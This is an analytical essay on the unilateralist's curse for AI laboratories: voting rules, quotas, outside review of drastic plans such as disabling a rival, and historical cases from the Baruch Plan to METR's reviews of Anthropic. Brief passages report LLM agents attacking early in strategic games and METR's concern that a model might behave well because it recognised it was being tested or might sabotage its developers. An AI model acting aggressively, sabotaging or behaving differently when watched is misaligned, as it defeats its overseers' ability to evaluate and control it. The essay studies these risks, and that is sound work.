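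Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa studied the source of such mistakes in a voting experiment published in 2014. Each volunteer voted alongside two computers and knew the rules that determined the computers' votes. Between 50% and 80% of the volunteers voted wrongly, depending on how much feedback they received, mostly because they had to imagine that their own vote was decisive. They drew the right conclusion much more often when they had seen the computers' votes than when they had to work out what those votes would be if their own mattered. An actor will probably learn more from hearing that two laboratories rejected his plan than from advice to imagine that everyone else has.

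Professionals can do better at allowing for the winner's curse. A 2003 study by Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter compared oil companies' bids for American offshore leases between 1954 and 1970 with what the tracts turned out to be worth. The companies allowed for the curse, and their bids were largely consistent with the theory. But they bid on many tracts, discovered how much oil each one held, and lost their own money when they overpaid, whereas someone contemplating a pivotal act has no earlier attempts to learn from.

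Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. The scenarios involved elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone who could force an outcome had the same goal but different information about whether the outcome would further it.

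People usually acted too often. They tended to force an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes declined to act even when it seemed desirable. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this reluctance reduced the number of mistaken actions.

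That sounds encouraging for AI laboratories, since there are few of them and the stakes are high. But if people hold back because they fear blame, their restraint is also weaker evidence that the plan is bad. When four colleagues stay silent, an actor may assume they all judged the plan harmful, though some may have liked it and wanted somebody else to take responsibility.

Baldava's *Unilateralist* describes one of the games in more detail and simulates it. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member privately receives a signal pointing to one box and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the signal is correct. Each member has to decide how reliable a signal for B must be before insisting on B.

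Baldava approximates the participants' average threshold at 76% in a group of three with a one-cent prize. The threshold is only about one percentage point higher in a group of fifty, and raising the prize to a dollar adds about four points at any group size. In his approximation of the equilibrium, players should require about 75% in a group of three, 83% in a group of five and 97% in a group of fifty. If everybody used 76%, a group of five would wrongly open B about 26% of the time when the prize was in A, and a group of fifty about 95% of the time. At the equilibrium thresholds, these rates would be about 14% and 5%.

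These are a student's fitted values from a course project, not the original data, but they agree with the jury experiment. In both, people behave about right in groups of three but don't become cautious enough as the group grows. In the game, fifty cautious players can do well because one of them may receive a signal that is almost certainly right, so it makes sense for the others to wait. If nobody can be more than 75% sure, waiting achieves much less, and informed people are rarely close to certain about the effects of a drastic step in AI.

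Merely knowing that one's choice is decisive may distort judgment. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, argue that the chance to tip a group's decision skews how people vote, in juries and elsewhere. Telling an actor that the decision depends on him could therefore affect his choice in ways unrelated to what the others know.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs (2026)* reports a related experiment that used language models instead of people. Two or three AI agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and a single attack ended the game. Adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Another agent able to attack would raise the risk even if each behaved as before, so the result doesn't show that the agents reasoned worse in larger groups. The agents were also in a security dilemma, where each may attack because it fears the others.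 They did not share a goal and disagree about how to reach it.

Every peaceful round gave the agents some evidence that the others were peaceful, but many attacked early, before they had much of that evidence. Early attacks remained common even in versions where the agents could send public messages. Laboratories that gave similar systems a say in whether to act against a rival could not assume that the systems would wait long enough to learn from other people's restraint.

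### How far AI laboratories could rely on it

There are few enough leading AI laboratories that an actor can consider each one separately. Suppose a laboratory is 75% confident that disabling a rival's project would do good, and knows that four others have not tried it. It learns that one never had the means and another was hoping to merge with the rival. The remaining two considered the plan and decided it would make matters worse. If the first two would have held back in any case, only the other two refusals count, and the laboratory's confidence should fall to 25%. If those two relied on the same consultant, they count as one refusal, and its confidence should fall only to 50%.

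With so few refusals, a mistake about any one of them matters a lot. A laboratory that has tools for breaking into a competitor's systems will probably not say so, so outsiders may not know which laboratories have them, and are even less likely to know whether anyone seriously considered using them. A laboratory could overestimate the evidence against its plan by counting rivals that never thought of it, or underestimate that evidence because it has never heard of a government team that considered the idea and gave it up.

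The laboratories also differ in what they assumed before looking at the evidence. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they began with the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions. When starting beliefs differ, a refusal is harder to interpret. A laboratory that has always thought advanced AI fairly safe will see little reason for a drastic step, whatever its latest research shows. To a more worried laboratory, its refusal mainly reflects that old disagreement. A refusal from someone who shares the actor's fears and still rejects the plan is much stronger evidence against it.

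Other people's restraint is the weakest evidence about the actions that people most want to check. Breaking into a rival's computers is a crime in many countries, which is enough to explain why most laboratories have not done it. Nobody has carried out a pivotal act either, but that is weak evidence against carrying one out if nobody has yet had an AI capable of it. Restraint is better evidence about publication. If six researchers know how to remove a model's safeguards, could publish the method tomorrow, and would gain credit for doing so, their silence is good evidence that they think publication would do harm.

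Laboratories could make their refusals more informative by recording them. A laboratory that seriously considered a drastic step and rejected it could write down whether it had the means to take the step, what it thought the step would achieve, and whether it rejected the step because of the likely effects or for another reason. A trusted intermediary could hold these records and tell a later actor how many independent groups had rejected a similar plan on its merits. The actor would then have actual refusals to consider, which people seem to handle better than imagined ones. Because the records would describe dangerous ideas, the intermediary would have to keep them secure.

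### Who could exploit it

A laboratory that wants to be the first to take a drastic step could feign restraint by announcing that it has studied the idea and found it too dangerous. If a well-meaning rival with a favourable signal believes the announcement, its confidence in the step will drop from 75% to 50%. Two such announcements from supposedly independent groups would lower it to 25%. The deceiver can continue its own preparations while the others stand aside.

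In a similar example, four nations agree to respect a vote on a geoengineering project, while a fifth wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues, who give this example, suggest that it might be fair to exclude the fifth. Excluding a party is harder when the evidence is restraint rather than votes, because there is no ballot to exclude it from and no agreed moment at which to ask it for a promise. The others can instead give little weight to statements that are easy to make whether or not they are sincere, including public pledges to slow down, and more weight to actions that are hard to fake, such as letting outsiders confirm that a laboratory has dismantled the tools it would need.

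The target of a drastic step could benefit from the same trick. For example, a reckless laboratory that fears sabotage has a reason to spread the story that several of its competitors considered sabotage and decided it would backfire.

Concealed attempts produce a different error. From the outside, a laboratory that secretly tried and failed looks the same as one that decided not to try. Suppose that two laboratories rejected a plan on its merits and a third attempted it in secret. An observer with a favourable signal would count three refusals and put his confidence in the plan at 10%. He should count two refusals and one favourable signal besides his own, which would leave him at 50%. The concealment therefore makes him too pessimistic about the plan. It also hides what went wrong, which might be more informative than all three laboratories' opinions. He also doesn't know that somebody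 may be about to try again.

Silence can also be mistaken for endorsement. A laboratory that has shared its plan with competitors might claim that they approve because none of them objected. If those competitors could have carried out the plan themselves and chose not to, their inaction is, if anything, evidence against it. Their silence would count in the plan's favour only if they had understood the plan, could easily have stopped it and had nothing to fear from doing so. A rival may keep quiet because its lawyers have told it not to comment, or because it would like someone else to take the risk. Anyone who wants to cite other laboratories' approval should have to obtain it explicitly.

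An actor who is eager to go ahead can misuse the calculation without deceiving anyone else. He can't observe the probability that the others would have held back whatever they thought of the plan, so he is free to assume it was high. By deciding that four critics were worried about their share price, he can raise his confidence from 3.6% to 66% without learning anything new about the plan. He should ask them for their reasons if he can do so safely. If he can't, he could find someone who knows those laboratories but doesn't know what he hopes to do, and ask that person to estimate how likely each laboratory would have been to act if it had thought the step worthwhile.

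## Choosing who votes and how many must agree

Actors who can talk to each other safely can vote instead of guessing what the others' silence means. In the earlier example, a majority vote produced far fewer mistakes than trying to allow for that silence. Whoever designs the vote has to decide who takes part, how many yes votes a plan needs, what happens if the voters can't agree, and who writes the question. Each of these choices can change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind about the plan.

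### Who votes

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone in a unilateralist situation should promote a majority vote among those able to carry out the initiative, accept the result, and encourage the others to accept it. With an odd number of voters, a majority vote in effect follows the middle, or median, estimate, so a single overly optimistic actor can't push a plan through. Voting also dilutes individual biases unless most of the voters lean the same way. The tallest-decides rule has neither advantage, because any bias in the tallest person becomes the group's bias. Even if that person judges as well as the others, he will wrongly approve an action worth −1 about five times as often as a majority of five would.

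If the actors can only imagine the vote, the result depends on how well they know each other. An actor who assumes everyone agrees with him will imagine a majority for whatever he already wants, and if all five actors do this, the risk returns to 58%. Bostrom and colleagues expect even inaccurate predictions to help somewhat, provided the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic. They don't claim to have found the best rules, and think a group would probably need to combine several, depending on its laws and how easily its members can communicate.

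Limiting the vote to those able to act has a practical advantage, since they are often easy to identify. But suppose three actors could carry out a plan and two of them favour it, while nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it might be morally better to let everyone affected vote. One could also argue for including everyone competent to judge the plan, whether or not they could carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open.

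Who should vote depends on what the vote is for. An accurate estimate of a plan's effects requires competent voters who formed their judgments separately, while consent requires asking the people who would bear the consequences, including those who know nothing about AI. A plan to disable a foreign data centre seems to require both. The designer of the procedure could ask each group for a separate approval, because in a single ballot the larger group would outvote the smaller.

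Bostrom and colleagues also leave open whether those who refuse to be bound by the result should have a vote, like the fifth nation in their geoengineering example. Suppose each of the five nations has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful project, and the project needs three yes votes. If the fifth nation favours the project, it will carry it out whatever the others think. If it doesn't, the project needs three of the other four. The risk is therefore about 17% whether or not the fifth nation has a vote, compared with 3% if all five accept the result. Since excluding it doesn't reduce the risk, the justification has to be fairness, because the other four have given up some of their freedom to act, or the hope that a nation will accept the result in order to get a vote.

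### How many must agree

Take the five actors from the original model, with errors of standard deviation 1, and let each vote yes if his estimate is above zero. Each has a 0.159 chance of approving an action worth −1. The chance that at least *k* of them approve is the sum, for *j* from *k* to 5, of

C(5, *j*) × 0.159^*j* × 0.841^(5 − *j*),

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of five. For an action worth +1, the two probabilities change places. The last two columns of the table assume that half the time all five voters share one error, and so vote identically, while the rest of the time their errors are independent.

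| Yes votes needed | Harmful action passes, independent errors | Good action passes, independent errors | Harmful action passes, errors shared half the time | Good action passes, errors shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 99.99% | 37% | 92% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% | 17% | 92% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 97% | 9.5% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% | 8.1% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42% | 7.9% | 63% |

If one member's agreement is enough to act, the group is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Requiring five members to agree almost eliminates harmful actions if their errors are independent, but the group then rejects a good action 58% of the time, a problem called spoiling.

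The best quota depends on the stakes. If a plan was equally likely to be good or harmful before the vote, a three-to-two vote in favor makes the odds 5.3 to 1 that it is good, so a designer should require a fourth vote only if going ahead with a harmful plan would be more than 5.3 times as bad as missing a good one. After a four-to-one vote the odds are 149 to 1, so a designer should require a fifth vote only if the harmful plan would be about 150 times as bad. People who disagree about pivotal acts disagree about this ratio, and each side will want the quota that suits its view of the plan. They are more likely to agree on a quota if they choose it before anyone proposes a particular plan.

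A higher quota doesn't prevent mistakes that all the voters share. In the last two columns, moving from a majority to unanimity reduces the risk of a harmful action only from 9.5% to 7.9%, while the chance of a good one falls from 91% to 63%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from cases where the five voters make the same error. If five laboratories rely on the same safety test, replacing two of them with voters who used a different test would help more than requiring all five to agree.

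Unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than a divided vote, because a dissenter shows that the voters were not all repeating one mistake. On the same assumptions, the odds that the plan is good are 149 to 1 after a vote of four to one in favor, but only about 8 to 1 after a vote of five to zero.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* uses similar reasoning to explain why the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases in Talmudic law, acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. A ruler who controls a court can get a unanimous conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so unanimity may show only that the judges were controlled. The court's junior judges also voted first, before their seniors could influence them.

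Laboratories could copy the voting order or use secret ballots. Copying the acquittal rule would be riskier, because a chief executive who controlled every vote could tell one employee to vote no. Dewan argues that such partial control costs more than controlling the whole court, but accepts that the rule doesn't suit a court packed with a permanent majority. When everybody approves a drastic plan, someone should at least check whether the voters were free to object and whether they relied on the same evidence.

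### When voters allow for each other's votes

So far the voters have reported their own opinions. But under a unanimity rule, they may set aside their doubts because they assume everyone else had good reason to vote yes, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed for juries.

Suppose that five voters each have a signal that is right 75% of the time about whether a plan is harmful, and that approving a harmful plan is as bad as rejecting a good one. If they all vote honestly, a unanimity rule passes a harmful plan 0.1% of the time and a good one 24% of the time. In equilibrium, however, voters with an unfavourable signal still vote yes about 57% of the time, so a harmful plan passes 14% of the time and a good one 57%. Simple majority does better than this on both counts, because honest voting is an equilibrium under that rule and would pass a harmful plan 10% of the time and a good one 90%.

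Unanimity does even worse relative to majority rule when there are more voters. With fifteen voters, a harmful plan passes 18% of the time under unanimity and less than 2% of the time under majority rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that as the group grows, the risk of either mistake falls towards zero under a rule requiring any fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

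The main reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000), argues that the result depends on leaving out two features of real juries. Jurors can talk before they vote, and a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. A juror who knows that her dissent may bring a new trial has less reason to vote against her own evidence. The jury experiment described earlier also gives unanimity some support, since groups that had to be unanimous made fewer wrongful convictions.

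Discussion helps only if people say what they think. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought." Discussion can also turn independent errors into shared ones if everybody defers to the first confident speaker. A group could get most of the benefit of both independent judgment and discussion by asking its members to write down their estimates separately, then discuss them, and only then vote.

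### Ties, deadlock and the wording of the question

Four voters can split evenly. Under the table's assumptions, an action worth −1 passes 12% of the time if a tie counts as approval and 1.4% of the time if it counts as rejection. Counting ties as rejection also lowers the chance of passing an action worth +1 from 99% to 88%. If the action is irreversible, a tie should normally count as rejection.

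Deciding what "no" should mean is harder when both action and inaction are dangerous. Suppose five laboratories need four votes to decide anything, and three want to stop training larger models while two want to continue. A motion to pause would fail, so training would continue, but a motion to train the next model would also fail, and training would stop. Whoever chooses the question therefore determines the result, even though the voters' opinions are the same in both cases.

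The options on the ballot matter as much. Suppose voters would most like to inspect a rival's project, but would rather disable it than do nothing. If the ballot offers only sabotage or nothing, they will approve sabotage. Someone other than the proposer should therefore draft the question, and voters should be able to add alternatives. The rules also need to specify whether a deadlock ends the matter or sends the plan back for more work, and how long that work may take. Without a time limit, anyone who likes the status quo can win by prolonging the discussion.

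### Consensus on superintelligence

One prominent proposal sets two quotas without giving a number for either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can keep such AI safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead, according to the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the institute's list of open letters counts 134,015 signatures.

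This gives scientists and the public a veto each, so the ban stays in force unless both agree to lift it. Russell describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the text requires more than safety measures, because the public could refuse to lift the ban even if every scientist were satisfied.

Much would depend on how "broad" is defined. Suppose that a project really is worth +1, and that 100 experts each have an independent 84% chance of recognising this. If consensus requires 80 of them to approve, the project will pass about 90% of the time, but if it requires 90, the project will pass only about 7% of the time. In a large group, the share who approve tends to be close to the expected share, so the threshold largely determines how obvious a project's safety must be. The statement, which is a public appeal, also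 doesn't specify which scientists count or who would declare that they agree. Whoever turned it into law would have to settle these details.

Public support is easier to measure, but the results depend on the question asked. Hardin reports that in the institute's own American poll, 64% of people thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't support the status quo as an opponent of the race. In a March 2026 poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited for the time being. These polls are good evidence that Americans want conditions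 on the technology, but they don't show how much support would satisfy the second condition or what people elsewhere would accept.

### Weighted votes in an international project

Governments have often avoided both unanimity and equal votes by giving some members more votes than others. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, early international bodies required unanimity, technical unions had begun to decide by majority vote by the early 20th century, and commodity organisations started to weight votes after the First World War. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank adopted weighted voting at the end of the Second World War.

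*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this to AI. It proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote according to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders would hold 15% between them, 10% would be reserved for countries that keep the rules, and other members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but would get no vote.

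Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought wants to make the project acceptable to Washington by giving other countries real influence over only a few important decisions.

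The second condition is the main check on the United States deciding alone, but the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves it out. The draft requires only two-thirds of the votes, and doesn't say whether shares held by companies still count in the total. If companies bought all 23% and those shares weren't counted, the American share of the votes would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. The United States could then take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The proposal's author calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

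With the founders' condition in place, at least six of the nine would have to agree. If each had independent errors like those in the table, the group would pass a harmful action 0.09% of the time and a good one 96% of the time. Those rates are better than five voters can achieve, but they are probably too optimistic. Forethought chose five of the founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and a mistake in shared intelligence can mislead several governments at once.

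The proposal also gives the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres, mainly to guard against the United States seizing control. If any one founder could use the switch alone, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of nine would misjudge a project worth +1. A switch that needed two or three founders would still protect against an American takeover without giving any single government a veto over the project's daily work.

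Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules of Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which required some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever.

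Most decisions were unanimous, and Intelsat had worldwide coverage by 1969. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its own power, and that a deadline can weaken a veto without abolishing it. It is much weaker evidence about drastic steps. A badly chosen satellite would only have wasted money, and the Europeans stayed partly because they knew they couldn't build a rival system. Countries that make essential parts of AI chips would have more leverage than the Europeans did, and a government that thought an AI project might kill everyone would probably not wait quietly for 60 days.

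### The veto in the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work. Once the system was operating, countries would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones they had. Enforcement was the difficulty, because a Security Council veto could block punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his answer: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He said he was concerned with the veto only on this subject, and argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which would leave no time for a long debate.

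Baruch was right that a country accused of secretly building bombs should not be able to block its own punishment, and the same applies to a laboratory accused of breaking an agreement on AI. But a group cannot take away a member's veto without that member's consent. Within days, delegates were privately calling Baruch's clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

By December the argument was also about procedure. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reported that Baruch had persistently demanded a yes-or-no vote. The Commission approved the plan in principle on 20 December, after the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, withdrew from the discussion. Time's *The Inflexibles* describes Baruch insisting that Gromyko agree within three days. Even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked the American approach, and Baruch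 eventually accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the report back for redrafting.

The Commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), records Gromyko's objections. He said the veto proposals amounted to revising the Charter, that control belonged within the Security Council system, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. He also wanted to go through the American proposals item by item, which the Australians saw as an attempt to start again after six months' work.

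The large majority achieved nothing, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The Department of Energy's *International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States enlarged its arsenal.

The voting rule alone doesn't explain why the Baruch Plan failed. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan's sequence also favoured the Americans, who would have kept their bombs until the control system worked. No voting threshold can produce agreement between countries that don't want the same thing. A better procedure might still have let every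 country refuse the treaty, but required those that joined to give up any vote on whether they had broken it. Somebody independent would have to establish the facts first, or members could remove a rival's vote just by accusing it.

### Who could exploit a vote

When a decision must be unanimous, a voter can demand payment for not using its veto. Suppose that a joint project needs all five laboratories to agree and would be worth 10 to each. If four have signed, the fifth can demand almost 40 for its signature, since the other four would still be slightly better off than with no project. Outsiders can't tell this kind of refusal from an honest judgment that the project is dangerous. If only four had to agree, the others could go ahead without the fifth, so it could no longer demand much. Lowering the quota doesn't help if the project can't work without everyone's participation, as with a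 pause that is worthless unless the leading laboratory stops. In that case, the designer of the vote can collect sealed votes simultaneously, so that no laboratory knows it is the last to agree, and require any laboratory that votes no to give reasons that others can check.

Leaders can base voting rights on capability. Intelsat's members based votes on telephone traffic and included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. This further inflated the American share by counting calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. A laboratory with the most computing power could similarly propose allocating votes by computing power and present this as realistic. Such a rule would reward members for buying more chips, even though the vote may be about whether to use them. Forethought concedes that its own list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population,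 but argues that nothing fairer may be feasible.

Letting a proposer call repeated votes on the same plan makes it more likely that a harmful plan will pass. A majority of five approves an action worth −1 only 3.1% of the time, but if the proposer can call ten votes and the voters form fresh, independent judgments each time, the chance that at least one vote passes is 27%. This recreates the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic meeting instead of the most optimistic actor. People usually remember their earlier reasons, so the real increase should be smaller, though a proposer can succeed in fewer attempts by waiting for a sympathetic voter to replace a sceptical one. A rejected plan should come back only if there is new evidence, and the people who rejected it should judge whether the evidence is new.

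Some voters take part but ignore the result if they lose. They gain either way, because a yes gives them the group's approval, and after a no, their rivals may stand aside while they prepare to act alone. A treaty can discourage this, but the vote itself cannot stop it. Forethought would enforce one of its quotas by encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. If this proved technically possible, a country that lost the vote could not take the model and go ahead, but it could still train another one in secret if it had enough chips outside the project.

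## Submitting a drastic plan to outside review

Voting helps little if all the voters trust the same mistaken analysis or answer to the same chief executive. Outside reviewers may notice what the group missed.

The original model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Five actors consider an action worth −1, and each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly favouring it. Each must now also convince a reviewer who judges as well as the actor does. If *r* is the chance that a reviewer wrongly agrees with an actor who favours the action, the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is

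1 − (1 − 0.159*r*)^5.

If the reviewers' errors are independent, *r* is also 0.159, and the risk falls from 58% to 12%. The table compares this with other arrangements and includes results for an action worth +1.

| Arrangement | Harmful action happens | Good action happens |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 58% | 99.99% |
| Each actor has an independent reviewer | 12% | 99.8% |
| Each actor's reviewer shares the actor's error half the time | 38% | 99.9% |
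| Each actor can try up to three independent reviewers | 28% | 99.99% |
| One reviewer decides for all five actors | 9% | 84% |

Much of the benefit disappears if reviewers think like the people they review, or if actors can seek second and third opinions. A single shared reviewer stops slightly more harmful actions but also blocks a good one 16% of the time. The figures assume that actors obey their reviewers. If one of the five ignores its reviewer, the risk in the second row doubles to 24%.

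### What a review of a plan must contain

Outside reviewers in AI usually examine a model, which they can run to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards work. Reviewers of a plan to disable a rival's data centre cannot try it out first, so they have to judge a prediction about how other people will behave, including the rival, the rival's government and whoever might take the rival's place.

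The proposer should start by stating why action is needed, specifically enough that reviewers could show the claim to be false. "The rival is reckless" is too vague to check. A better version is "Within three months the rival will finish training a system that it can't control, and no government will intervene," because reviewers can look for evidence against the date, the technical claim and the political claim.

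Reviewers also need a list of alternatives, such as warning the rival, telling a regulator, offering technical help or waiting another month. For each, the proposer should say whether anyone has tried it and what would be lost by trying it first. Reviewers should be free to add to the list, since a proposer who has spent a year preparing for sabotage may have stopped considering other options.

Reviewers need the original evidence, not just a summary, including whatever counts against the plan. They also need to know how many separate sources it comes from, since ten alarming memos about a rival might all trace back to one disgruntled employee. Staff who doubt the plan should be able to talk to the reviewers without their managers present.

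The reviewers should then assume that the central claim is wrong and work out what the plan would do. If the rival's system was harmless, the proposer would have destroyed valuable work and perhaps provoked a government for nothing. The plan might also fail even if the claim is right, for example if the rival restarts its project at a hidden site with fewer safety staff. Reviewers should compare these harms with the harm of doing nothing.

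Finally, the proposer has to state who would gain power from the plan. A laboratory that shuts down every competitor will control the most advanced AI in the world, even if it never wanted to. Reviewers could ask whether the proposer would still support the plan if a different laboratory carried it out and kept the advantage. If it would not, it is relying on its own trustworthiness, and the reviewers will need evidence for that too.

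Any approval should cover one specific step, expire on a fixed date and list the facts that would cancel it. Otherwise a laboratory could obtain permission during a crisis and use it two years later.

No AI laboratory appears to ask outsiders to review plans directed at other actors, and no outside body seems to offer such reviews, though a secret arrangement could exist, particularly within a government. The United States already has a procedure for secret plans against foreign targets. The president must approve a covert action in writing and report it to the intelligence committees of Congress, normally before it begins. The committees can object or try to cut off the money, but they have no formal veto. This shows that people outside the executive can read a drastic plan in advance, though they are still officials of the country that would carry it out.

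### The journals and the flu papers

Biologists have more public experience of reviewing irreversible steps, because they have had to decide whether to publish dangerous findings. In early 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, editors of leading journals including *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* agreed to screen papers for security risks. If an editor concluded that a paper's possible harm outweighed its benefit, the paper should be changed or not published.

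Each journal still decided for itself, so an author whom one editor turned away could try another. In a survey of biomedical editors that David Resnik and colleagues published in 2011, fewer than 8% of the 155 respondents said their journal had a written policy on research that others could misuse. An agreement among prominent editors raises standards at their own journals but does not remove the unilateralist's curse from publishing as a whole.

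The best-known test came later that year, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

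The journals delayed publication. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and supported publishing Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Both papers appeared within three months.

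The members had some good reasons to change their minds. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air did not die, so the virus looked less dangerous than many readers of the first version had assumed. The board had also learned that there was no practical way to share the missing details only with scientists who needed them. But one member, Michael Osterholm, complained to the National Institutes of Health that officials had arranged a meeting "designed to produce the outcome that occurred." He thought the board had heard too much from people with an interest in publication.

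Outsiders would struggle to settle Osterholm's complaint, because new evidence and pressure both favored publication. The case shows how much reviewers depend on whoever supplies their information. The December vote was unanimous, but everyone had read the same two manuscripts, and if those were misleading, they misled the whole board. A review of a drastic plan should therefore include at least one person whose job is to gather evidence independently of the proposer.

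The review also came too late. The experiments were finished and Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, so the board could only discuss what to do with the results. A laboratory planning a unilateral safety action would make the same mistake if it called in reviewers only after building its tools for breaking into other people's systems. By then the staff will want to use the tools, and somebody may steal them.

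The board could only advise, and it was influential because the journals chose to listen. The Dutch government had more direct power and made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. It granted the licence in April.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public reviews in AI come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has checked several of these reports using material the public can't see.

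METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found weak reasoning in several places, and worried that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a drastic plan, such as a pivotal act, would have no such reassurance, because they would have to decide whether to approve it before anyone could see its effects.

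In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, which relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's size and wording and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer who sees only what the proposer submits can therefore wrongly accept or wrongly reject the proposer's conclusion.

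Anthropic revised both reports in response. METR reviewed the original and revised versions of each, published both reviews, and advised readers to rely on the review of the original. Plan reviewers could do the same, because a proposer who rewrites a plan until the objections disappear may have improved only its presentation, and later readers need the first version to tell whether the plan itself improved.

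By the autumn METR had much more access. Over about eleven weeks it studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public report understated the acceleration.

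Readers can't fully check this estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

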